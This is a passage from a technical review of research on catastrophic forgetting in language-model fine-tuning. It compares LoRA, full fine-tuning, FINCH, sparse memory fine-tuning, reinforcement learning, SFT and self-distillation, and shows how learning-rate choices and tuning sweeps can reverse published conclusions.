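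Hypervolume doesn't show where along the curves two methods differ. When Avent and colleagues compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits, the networks performed similarly with weak privacy protection, but one did much better with strong protection. Another run can also raise a method's hypervolume but never lower it, so a fair comparison gives both recipes similar numbers of runs. Adding P6, for example, would raise recipe A's first score from 336 to 340.5.

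Other summaries score one model per method instead of a frontier. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) ranks 12 unlearning methods on four measures and averages the ranks. Averaging ranks ignores the size of the differences, and adding another method can change which of two existing methods ranks higher.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the measures is low. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials, then scored removal, utility and privacy from 0 to 1. Privacy here means how closely the model's response to the unwanted data resembles that of a model that never saw it. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for removal, 0.79 for utility and 0.003 for privacy:

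With privacy: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79 + 1/0.003) ≈ 0.009

Without privacy: 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) ≈ 0.87

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods on the first score and first on the second. The tuning used only removal and utility, because privacy tests need a model trained without the unwanted data, which is seldom available in practice. That model is the ideal result of unlearning, yet its scores for removal and utility (0.31 and 0.99) have a harmonic mean of only about 0.47. The two-part score therefore rewards gradient difference for suppressing the unwanted answers well beyond what unlearning requires.

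## How the learning rate can reverse a comparison

Comparing whole curves can still mislead if each curve comes from a single learning rate. A dispute over whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning shows how this happens.

### LoRA at one learning rate per method

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they ran one experiment on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary documents (continued pretraining) and another on at most about 100 million tokens of questions with answers (instruction fine-tuning). The target score was accuracy on HumanEval (164 programming problems) for code and on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) for mathematics. Retention was the average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science.

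The tradeoff curves in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" give mixed support for the claim in its title. For each experiment, the table pairs one LoRA model of rank 256 with one fully fine-tuned model. Each cell gives the target score, then retention.

| Experiment | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4%, 61.7% (20 billion tokens) | 21.8%, 59.9% (4 billion tokens) |
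| Code, instructions | 49.8%, 63.1% (4 epochs) | 49.7%, 44.6% (8 epochs) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.2%, 61.6% (20 billion tokens) | 29.3%, 61.8% (20 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 62.5%, 59.9% (4 epochs) | 64.1%, 59.9% (2 epochs) |

The LoRA model dominates in both code pairs, and the fully fine-tuned model in both mathematics pairs. The two curves for mathematics instructions lie close together, so neither model dominates in other pairs taken from them. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seemed preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that it was hard to say whether the two methods trade off learning and forgetting in fundamentally different ways.

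Only the length of training varies along each of these curves. The researchers chose the learning rates beforehand by training models on the instruction data for two epochs at a range of rates and comparing their target scores. LoRA's scores improved as the rate rose, until training broke down. Its best rates were 5 × 10⁻⁴ for code and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for mathematics, which are 10 and 20 times the best rates for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was less sensitive to the rate, and two other rates for code and three for mathematics reached at least 90% of the best score. The tradeoff curves omit these other rates, so they can't show whether full fine-tuning at a lower rate would have learned almost as much and forgotten less.

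In the experiment on continued pretraining on code, both methods used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA needed a higher rate on the instruction data. If it also needs one for continued pretraining, then the low rate partly explains why it learned less.

### The same comparison with a sweep

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with several learning rates per method. They trained their own GPT-2 model of about 123 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned it and used the loss on held-out text for both axes, measuring forgetting on web text and learning on the new task. Both measures respond to small changes, although neither shows which abilities the model gained or lost.

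The mathematics experiments used four learning rates for full fine-tuning and five for LoRA at each of four ranks, with a checkpoint evaluated every 300 steps. This gave roughly 80 candidate points for full fine-tuning and 100 for each LoRA rank. LoRA had more chances to reach the frontier, yet for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much. Higher ranks generally came closer to full fine-tuning.

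Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one epoch on the mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues had used. This time they measured accuracy, and full fine-tuning again had the better frontier. When they kept only the learning rate with the best mathematics score for each method, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. At some lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA.

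The two papers' results are therefore compatible. At the learning rate that learns best, full fine-tuning makes large changes to the model and forgets a lot. Lowering the rate makes it learn less and forget less, which is the behaviour the earlier paper attributed to LoRA.

The plot of best learning rates also contains a smaller reversal. LoRA forgot more at rank 64 than at rank 256, although forgetting usually increases with rank. This happened because training at rank 256 failed at the highest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the rank-256 model in the plot was trained at a lower one.

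These experiments don't settle the question for code. The Llama-2-7B test covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning preferable. LoRA's largest advantage in Biderman and colleagues' data was on code instructions, where it scored 18.5 points higher on retention with almost the same HumanEval score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on code, but they list LoRA learning rates for that model only for mathematics. Both models are also small or old by current standards. The result shows only that LoRA's advantage can disappear after a learning-rate sweep.

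### Matching the optimizer to the model

Liu and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the most common choice, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, which developers have used for several recent large models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. The researchers trained one GPT-2 model with each optimizer, then fine-tuned both models with both optimizers on mathematics, code and general instructions. In all six combinations of model and task, the optimizer from the original training gave the better tradeoff, a pattern they call optimizer-model consistency. Models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight, learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

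Their explanation starts from an approximation. After long pretraining, the loss on the original data is near a minimum, so a small change ΔW to a weight matrix raises that loss by roughly

½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the input that the matrix receives when the model reads the original data. Forgetting then depends on how strongly the change acts on those inputs.

Suppose the input x is a list of 100 numbers with Euclidean length 1, and an AdamW-like step changes each weight by at most η. Each output can then shift by at most η times the sum of the absolute values in x. If x has a single 1 and 99 zeros, the sum is 1. If all 100 numbers are 0.1, the sum is 10, so the same step can shift the output ten times as much. For a Muon-like step, the bound on the shift depends on the length of x, which is 1 in both cases, so the bound is no smaller when most of the numbers are near zero.

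The measurements fit this account. Models trained with AdamW had inputs concentrated on fewer numbers, which suits further AdamW steps, while those trained with Muon had more evenly spread inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that a matching optimizer is close to optimal, but only under several simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the loss.

If a team fine-tunes a Muon-trained model with AdamW, full fine-tuning may forget more than it needs to, which may also make LoRA look better by comparison. The optimizer probably doesn't explain the original dispute over LoRA, though, because Biderman and colleagues used a variant of Lion, which Liu and colleagues place in the same family as AdamW.

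A model that starts out better can still have a worse tradeoff curve. Before fine-tuning, the Muon-trained GPT-2 had a loss of 3.20 on the mathematics data, compared with 3.51 for the AdamW-trained model. After each was fine-tuned with its own optimizer, the Muon model's tradeoff on mathematics was slightly worse. The researchers suspect that Muon memorises examples before it has fully learned their patterns. In a test where half the text was scrambled, Muon memorised more of the scrambled passages than AdamW did and fewer of the intact ones. The researchers couldn't repeat the optimizer comparison at 7 billion parameters because there was no Muon-trained open model of a suitable size.

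### Why larger steps forget more

A higher learning rate could cause more forgetting only because the model learns more of the new task. To rule this out, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each on dialogue data, using a range of constant learning rates, and tested checkpoints on six multiple-choice benchmarks. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on the benchmarks. Marek and colleagues had found the same pattern in their experiments on English and Spanish.

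At equal training loss, the higher learning rates also changed the models' internal representations more. Rofin and colleagues measured this change as the angle between the main directions of variation in each model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

To find out why, they examined points along individual training steps. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The last part of a long step therefore changes the representations about as much as the first part but lowers the loss less.

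Suppose, as an invented example, that every step of length s shifts the representations by s units and lowers the loss by s − s²/20 units.

| Step length | Loss reduction per step | Steps to lower the loss by 45 | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 90 |

Both runs end at the same loss, but the run with the higher learning rate shifts the representations almost twice as far. It also finishes in about a third of the steps, which is why people use higher rates.

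The effect of a given learning rate also depends on the model. Rofin and colleagues relate this to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the model's weights. In a sharper region, the same step overshoots more. They found that models became sharper late in pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate, and that fine-tuning these later checkpoints caused more forgetting. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting rose abruptly when the pretraining rate began to fall. The same fine-tuning rate may therefore cause more forgetting in one base model than in another.

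The evidence on sharpness is mostly correlational. When the researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the learning rate, sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the substitute data affected the result. Their main curves also use training loss, which doesn't measure performance on fresh examples of the new task, so the curves don't show how much a lower rate would reduce that performance.

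### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues derive a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step. Their method, FINCH, is the loss-adaptive schedule that kept general abilities almost intact in the experiment on invented authors. If η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch, then

rise in loss on old tasks ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The argument has three steps:

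1. In plain gradient descent, the weights move a distance of η times the length of the gradient.
2. If the network is smooth enough, moving the weights a short distance changes the log-probability of any old answer by at most a constant times that distance, plus a smaller term for curvature.
3. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times √L. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the training answers, and the inequality behind the earlier √(D/2) bound limits that gap.

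For small η, the first term matters most. At a constant learning rate, a batch with a loss of 4 has a limit four times as high as a batch with a loss of 0.25, because √4 = 2 and √0.25 = 0.5. FINCH evens this out by setting η in proportion to 1/√L, which makes the rate four times as high at a loss of 0.25 as at a loss of 4. In practice, the schedule uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

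The bound motivates this schedule but doesn't prove that it works. It limits how much a model can forget, but actual forgetting may be far lower and follow another pattern. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, whose steps depend much less on the overall size of the gradient. Consistent with that difference, reducing the maximum gradient length from 1 to 0.01 in a control experiment on Qwen3-4B lowered the average benchmark loss only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

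The researchers tested FINCH with two models on three tasks: facts about invented authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician, a language with little training data. Each cell below gives the target score, then the average change on four general benchmarks, in points. The Galician score is a win rate against the original model, adjusted for ties.

| Task and model | SFT | SFT, small rate | LoRA | FINCH |
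|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5, −9.6 | 65.8, −1.5 | 82.3, −7.4 | 83.3, +0.1 |
| Authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3, −9.0 | 69.5, −1.4 | 82.0, −5.3 | 84.3, −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5, −10.9 | 56.7, +0.6 | 51.7, −2.1 | 65.0, −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8, −9.6 | 51.7, −0.1 | 53.3, −2.1 | 56.7, +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0, −14.3 | 77.5, −0.7 | 90.5, −13.4 | 90.0, −2.4 |
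| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0, −8.5 | 94.0, −1.8 | 97.0, −6.1 | 98.5, −0.5 |

Across the six rows, ordinary SFT loses 61.9 points and FINCH loses 3.9, so the paper claims 93% less forgetting. But lowering SFT's learning rate alone cuts the loss to 4.9 points, a 92% reduction. FINCH's main advantage over SFT at the lower rate is that its target score is higher in every row, by an average of 10.4 points.

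### How tuning affects the FINCH comparison

For ordinary SFT, Prashant and colleagues tried six learning rates, two batch sizes and up to five epochs, then reported the checkpoint with the best target score on validation data. The same selection rule made full fine-tuning look prone to forgetting in the dispute over LoRA. For the small-rate baseline, they chose the highest rate that lost less than 2 points on the general benchmarks. The table therefore shows only two extremes of SFT, and would omit a run that lost 3 or 4 points but learned nearly as much as FINCH. They chose FINCH's own base rate by grid search, but don't say whether the search considered forgetting.

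The FINCH researchers searched a less suitable range of learning rates for LoRA: 2 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻² and 2 × 10⁻¹. Liu and colleagues, who also used AdamW, searched from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on Llama-2-7B, and their rank-256 model failed at the highest rate. Three of the four FINCH rates are at least four times that rate. None of the four is in the lower range where LoRA would be likely to forget less, so the table is weak evidence of LoRA's best tradeoff.

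Selection by target score may also explain an odd result for WiSE-FT, which averages the original and tuned weights. On the author facts, the averaged Qwen3-4B model lost 15.7 points, compared with 9.6 for ordinary SFT at almost the same target score, even though moving halfway back to the original model should usually reduce forgetting. If averaging weakens what a model has learned, choosing the best target score afterwards will favour runs that trained very aggressively. The two models would then differ in how they were trained as well as in averaging, and the gap between them would be weak evidence about the effect of averaging.

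A full comparison would plot every SFT run beside every FINCH run. FINCH might still do better, since a schedule that responds to the loss can adjust in ways that no preset schedule can. It also did well outside the main benchmarks. After Qwen3-4B learned the author facts, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary SFT.

### The sweeps behind sparse memory fine-tuning

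Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) also claim dominance for their method in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They replaced part of one layer in a language model with a memory of a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. During fine-tuning, their method updates only the slots that the current batch uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. This is meant to keep new facts from overwriting much of what the model already knows.

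The researchers taught 1.3-billion-parameter models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. On NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, the score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. They then varied the settings of each method and plotted accuracy on the new facts against the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Sparse memory fine-tuning had the best tradeoff in this plot, but the researchers did not search the settings of the three methods equally.

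| Method | Settings varied | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4 learning rates | 4 |
| LoRA | 3 ranks, 4 scales, 3 learning rates | 36 |
| Sparse memory | 6 numbers of slots, 2 learning rates | 12 |

Lin and colleagues left out runs in which learning failed. For full fine-tuning, the two higher rates left the model below its starting point on both tests, so at most two points remain, at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each fact also received only about one training step, so the model would have had little time to learn at a lower rate. Lin and colleagues did not include the experiment that could help full fine-tuning most, a lower rate with several steps per fact. The findings of Rofin and colleagues suggest that it might reach the same target score with less forgetting.

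Too little tuning is a less convincing explanation for LoRA's result. LoRA was tested with three times as many combinations of settings as the new method, not counting the choice of which weight matrices to adapt. Its lowest learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The methods also used different optimizers, SGD for sparse memory fine-tuning and AdamW for the baselines. Lin and colleagues chose the better optimizer for each method, and report that sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when all three used AdamW. The models had different architectures too, and the one with the memory layer started with higher scores. Part of its lead on the plot may therefore predate fine-tuning, so it would be fairer to compare each model's change from its own starting score.

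When Lin and colleagues updated every memory slot that a batch used, the model learned roughly as many facts as with the selective method but lost more of its other abilities. Both methods used the memory model, so this is better evidence that choosing the slots carefully reduces forgetting than the comparison with two runs of full fine-tuning, which used a different architecture.

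## Supervised against on-policy training

The learning rate is also central to a broader dispute over whether on-policy training causes less forgetting than SFT. If it does, a team that wants to keep a model's other abilities has a reason to train it on its own answers, even though generating them takes extra compute.

### Frontiers for reinforcement learning and SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues argued for on-policy training in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, using the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. In mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only answers with the correct final result. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no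 penalty for moving away from the original model.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the six general benchmarks used to measure retention hardly changed as accuracy on the target task rose. They fell with SFT, most steeply when the target task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier ability at modest target accuracy, then lost it quickly as accuracy approached its highest values. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same tradeoff.

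These frontiers cover many runs, so one badly chosen learning rate can't explain them. The published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT, with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and only 10 for reinforcement learning. The plotted curves only approximate the frontiers. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to all models within 2 accuracy points of the frontier, so the plots are too imprecise to establish differences of a point or two.

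### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method produced the model. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

forgetting ≈ f( average over x of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) )

Here f is a quadratic curve fitted to the runs. The paper calls this relationship an empirical forgetting law. It would be useful because it needs only the prompts the team is already training on, not tests of the old abilities.

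For the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting between runs (R² = 0.71). For a closer test, the researchers built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the digit task, the network answered with a digit, which counted as correct if it was even or odd like the one in the picture. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different patterns of answers could therefore reach perfect accuracy, just as many different texts can solve a mathematics problem.

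Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, but SFT needed a specific label for each example, so the researchers used two sets of labels. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. There were about 500 models per method, counting checkpoints. The two sets of labels gave different frontiers, but forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved fit less well, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and measures of change in the network's internal activity reached about 0.5.

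### Oracle labels

If KL divergence determines forgetting, then SFT should forget very little when its labels require as small a divergence as possible. The digit task is simple enough to calculate those labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network sees an even digit and gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Original network | Closest correct labels | Every even digit labelled 0 |
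|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The closest correct labels come from removing the wrong answer and scaling up the rest in proportion. With the labels' distribution first, their KL divergence from the original network is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. Labelling everything 0 gives ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats. (The opposite order gives infinity in both cases, because the labels rule out an answer that the network considered possible.)

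SFT on these oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning and had the best tradeoff in the experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to train a network on answers from one already trained with reinforcement learning, and the two networks' tradeoffs matched. So in this setting, when SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, it was because of the answers the network was trained to imitate.

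The same calculation suggests why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Let p be the model's current distribution over answers, S the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − ln p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals p(·|S), the current distribution with the wrong answers removed. Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers produces that distribution. Each step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 therefore pulls the model towards the nearest distribution that is always correct, whereas SFT pulls it towards the distribution of the outside answers.

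The paper proves that repeating such steps leads to the closest fully correct model, but only for a family of models with a convenient geometry that neural networks do not generally have. The theorem also puts the tuned model first when measuring distance, while the forgetting law puts the original model first.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by pushing the model away from wrong answers. An experiment on the chemistry task tested two more methods to separate this difference from the first. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other used outside answers, both correct and incorrect, and behaved like SFT. This suggests that the difference in behavior comes from the source of the answers.

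### Forward and reverse KL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. They trained on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the gain on the target task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in points.

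| Model and target task | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less in every row, though SFT learned more in three of them. Removing GRPO's usual KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval, so the penalty is not the main reason for the low forgetting.

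The proposed explanation depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Let π\* be the ideal distribution of answers. SFT minimises the forward divergence, KL(π\*‖π), which is large if the model gives a low probability to any answer in π\*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π\*), which is large if the model produces answers that π\* does not contain. Forward KL makes the model spread out to cover all of π\*, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one part and leave out the rest. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting.

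Chen and colleagues simulated both cases with bell curves. The ideal distribution had one peak for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve that started on the old peak, forward KL preserved more of the old knowledge, as usually expected. By the time the model had learned the new task to a set level, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. But when the model had two bell curves, one on the old peak and one spare, reverse KL moved the spare curve onto the new peak and barely changed the other. Forward KL took probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12. The researchers argue that a language model resembles the model with two curves because it can already do many things.

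*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a two-peak model trained by forward KL on new data alone reaches its lowest loss when the old peak has no weight, because any probability left there is unavailable for the new data.

These models have no prompts, so old and new answers compete for the same probability. In a language model, learning to answer chemistry questions takes no probability directly from answers to coding questions, so the damage has to come through the shared weights. The theorem also describes where training would end, but real runs stop much earlier. In the two-peak simulation, Chen and colleagues tried only two learning rates for forward KL. The higher one caused the forgetting, and the lower one, 15 times smaller, failed to learn the new peak within 1,000 steps. A rate in between, or a longer run at the lower rate, might have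 done better. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new peak was far from the spare curve.

Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the oracle-label result. In Self-SFT, the original model answers each prompt five times, and SFT uses only the correct answers. By the equation above, these answers come from the closest distribution that is always correct, so Self-SFT should cause very little forgetting. But when trained this way on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with outside answers. The tuned model had also moved far from the original in KL divergence. One possible reason is that, with at most five answers per prompt and a high learning rate, the model memorised those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. Labels close to the original model are then not enough to keep the tuned model close to it.

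Generating new answers at the start of every epoch reduced forgetting to mild levels or none, with target accuracy comparable to or higher than SFT's. Chen and colleagues conclude that training data need only be approximately on-policy. They also found that a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting in Self-SFT models, but these models did not reach the same target accuracy even after ten epochs.

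### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many tasks come only with examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns on-policy from the same examples as SFT. It uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
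2. The teacher sees the prompt along with an example answer. It gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's text.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a running average.

The method depends on the teacher making good use of the example. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks unaided. With the example, it solved all of them, and its answers stayed closer to the original model's (0.68 nats) than those of a model after SFT (1.26 nats). A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak a teacher, and SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry.

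With the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT raised accuracy on chemistry from 32.1% to 66.2% but lowered the average on six general benchmarks from 65.5% to 53.4%. SDFT reached 70.2% on chemistry and lowered the benchmark average only to 64.5%. The researchers also trained one model on three tasks in turn. With SFT, accuracy on each task fell once training on the next began, while SDFT maintained accuracy on all three.

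SDFT complicates the explanation based on reverse KL. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues derived the method with reverse KL but found that forward KL from teacher to student worked best as the loss on each token. The student still generates the training text, so if SDFT causes little forgetting, on-policy training is a more likely reason than the direction of the KL.

For every method, they chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the target task. Their SFT search included a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16, but they would have discarded that run if another scored slightly higher on the task, even if the other run caused far more forgetting.

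### The reruns with lower learning rates

Joshi and colleagues used that combination to challenge the result. They repeated the tool-use experiment on the same model with the released data, and their score for the original model came within about half a point of the published score. All tuned models in this table were trained for two epochs, and scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Tool use | Instructions (IFEval) | Code (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Average of six benchmarks |
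|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.24 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 71.76 | 64.97 |
| SDFT | 67.35 | 69.11 | 65.44 | 71.57 | 64.39 |
| SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.35 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 70.48 | 54.26 |
| SFT, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch 16 | 66.32 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 71.57 | 63.54 |

These are the two SFT runs described earlier, which differ by 1.03 points on tool use and 9.27 points on the benchmarks. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. Of the three tuned models, SDFT has the highest benchmark average and ties for the highest tool-use score, but it leads the gentler SFT run by only about one point on each.

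Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. They took the learning rates for the original SFT runs from the released training script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size. Each cell gives the change on the target task, then the average change on five other tasks, in points.

| Target task and model | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
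|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | +9.34, −33.00 | +12.13, +0.55 | +11.95, −1.22 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | +22.56, −25.92 | +18.16, −1.60 | +21.39, −1.97 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | +4.32, −24.00 | +6.23, −2.72 | +8.65, −0.09 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.2-1B | +26.25, −20.77 | +24.61, −3.88 | +21.60, −0.26 |

In the first row, a loss of 33 points becomes a small gain, and the model also learns the target task better. In the other three rows, most of the forgetting disappears.

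The appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the script uses a rate ten times higher. At the script's rate, Joshi and colleagues got losses close to the published ones. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a smaller batch, the model lost only 1.60 points after SFT on IFEval. The published SFT runs therefore probably used the higher rate.

The sequential test gave a similar result. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both stages, the SFT model reached 64.26% on tool use but forgot much of its chemistry, as in the original experiment. They then lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16 in the second stage only. With these settings, the SFT model learned tool use and kept both chemistry and its general abilities about as well as the SDFT model. It also learned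 a third task without severe forgetting. This task used questions from the US bar exam because the data for the original medical task were unavailable.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* had already reported that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage at comparable target performance. The reruns also show that the choice of settings accounts for much of the gap in published comparisons between SFT and on-policy methods.

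### What remains of the on-policy advantage

The reruns disprove the claim that a model must train on its own answers to learn without severe forgetting. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that on-policy training usually gives a somewhat better tradeoff or is easier to tune.

On MMLU, GRPO still dominates the gentler SFT run with the 1-billion-parameter model, but SFT dominates with the larger model, where GRPO's target score varied by several points between runs. Neither method dominates on IFEval at either size. The comparison also favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues changed SFT's settings to improve retention but ran GRPO at one configuration per case. They left out Countdown, where GRPO's lead had been largest, because the released SFT answers contain no reasoning. That lead may therefore be due as much to poor SFT examples as to off-policy training.

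SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT before forgetting became severe, and when it did forget badly, it usually lost less. It also kept a clear advantage on the bar-exam questions after the researchers tuned both methods for gain and retention together. The tolerance for different learning rates is useful to a team that can do only a few runs, although each run takes more computation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues put SDFT's computation at about 2.5 times that of SFT, while Joshi and colleagues estimate 1.9 times for training alone.

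The frontiers in *RL's Razor* are harder to dismiss than the other comparisons. The SFT sweep behind them already included a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16, and the plots would have shown any model that learned well and forgot little. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun those experiments. Learning rates below 1 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest in the sweep, might have helped, and the base model was smaller than the one in the tool-use rerun. Until someone repeats the experiment with a wider sweep, *RL's Razor* remains the best evidence that reinforcement learning has a better frontier than SFT.

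Other papers still report a large gap. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared SFT models with the models they came from and found an average loss of 33.2 points in general capabilities. It is unclear from this figure how much they would have lost with settings chosen for retention. In *CFA* (2026), reinforcement learning changed the benchmark averages of four text-only models by less than one point. The models forgot more when the new task contradicted what they had already learned. Training on arithmetic with swapped operator meanings lowered the score on ordinary mathematics problems from 25.5 to 13.8.

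SFT can also train on answers from an outside source while using a separate method to protect the model's old abilities. Marek and colleagues had a model generate text before fine-tuning, then mixed this text into the training batches as replay. This let the model train quickly at a high learning rate with much less forgetting than that rate would otherwise cause. To get such text from a chat model, they prompted it with only the marker that begins a document, and it produced passages resembling its original training data. On the Verilog task, a KL penalty on this text removed nearly all the forgetting.

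### Testing the KL law

Joshi and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, so their results neither confirm nor refute the forgetting law. Under that law, forgetting depends on how far the model has moved, regardless of the training method. A gentle SFT run that forgets little fits the law well if its divergence is also small. Their two SFT runs on tool use would make a good test, because they share a method and a dataset and have almost the same target accuracy, but differ by nine points in retention. If the law holds, the run that forgot more should have a much larger divergence.

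Chen and colleagues did test the law, with less support. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. They published these values for two small models, with the loss on other tasks in points followed by the KL divergence:

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
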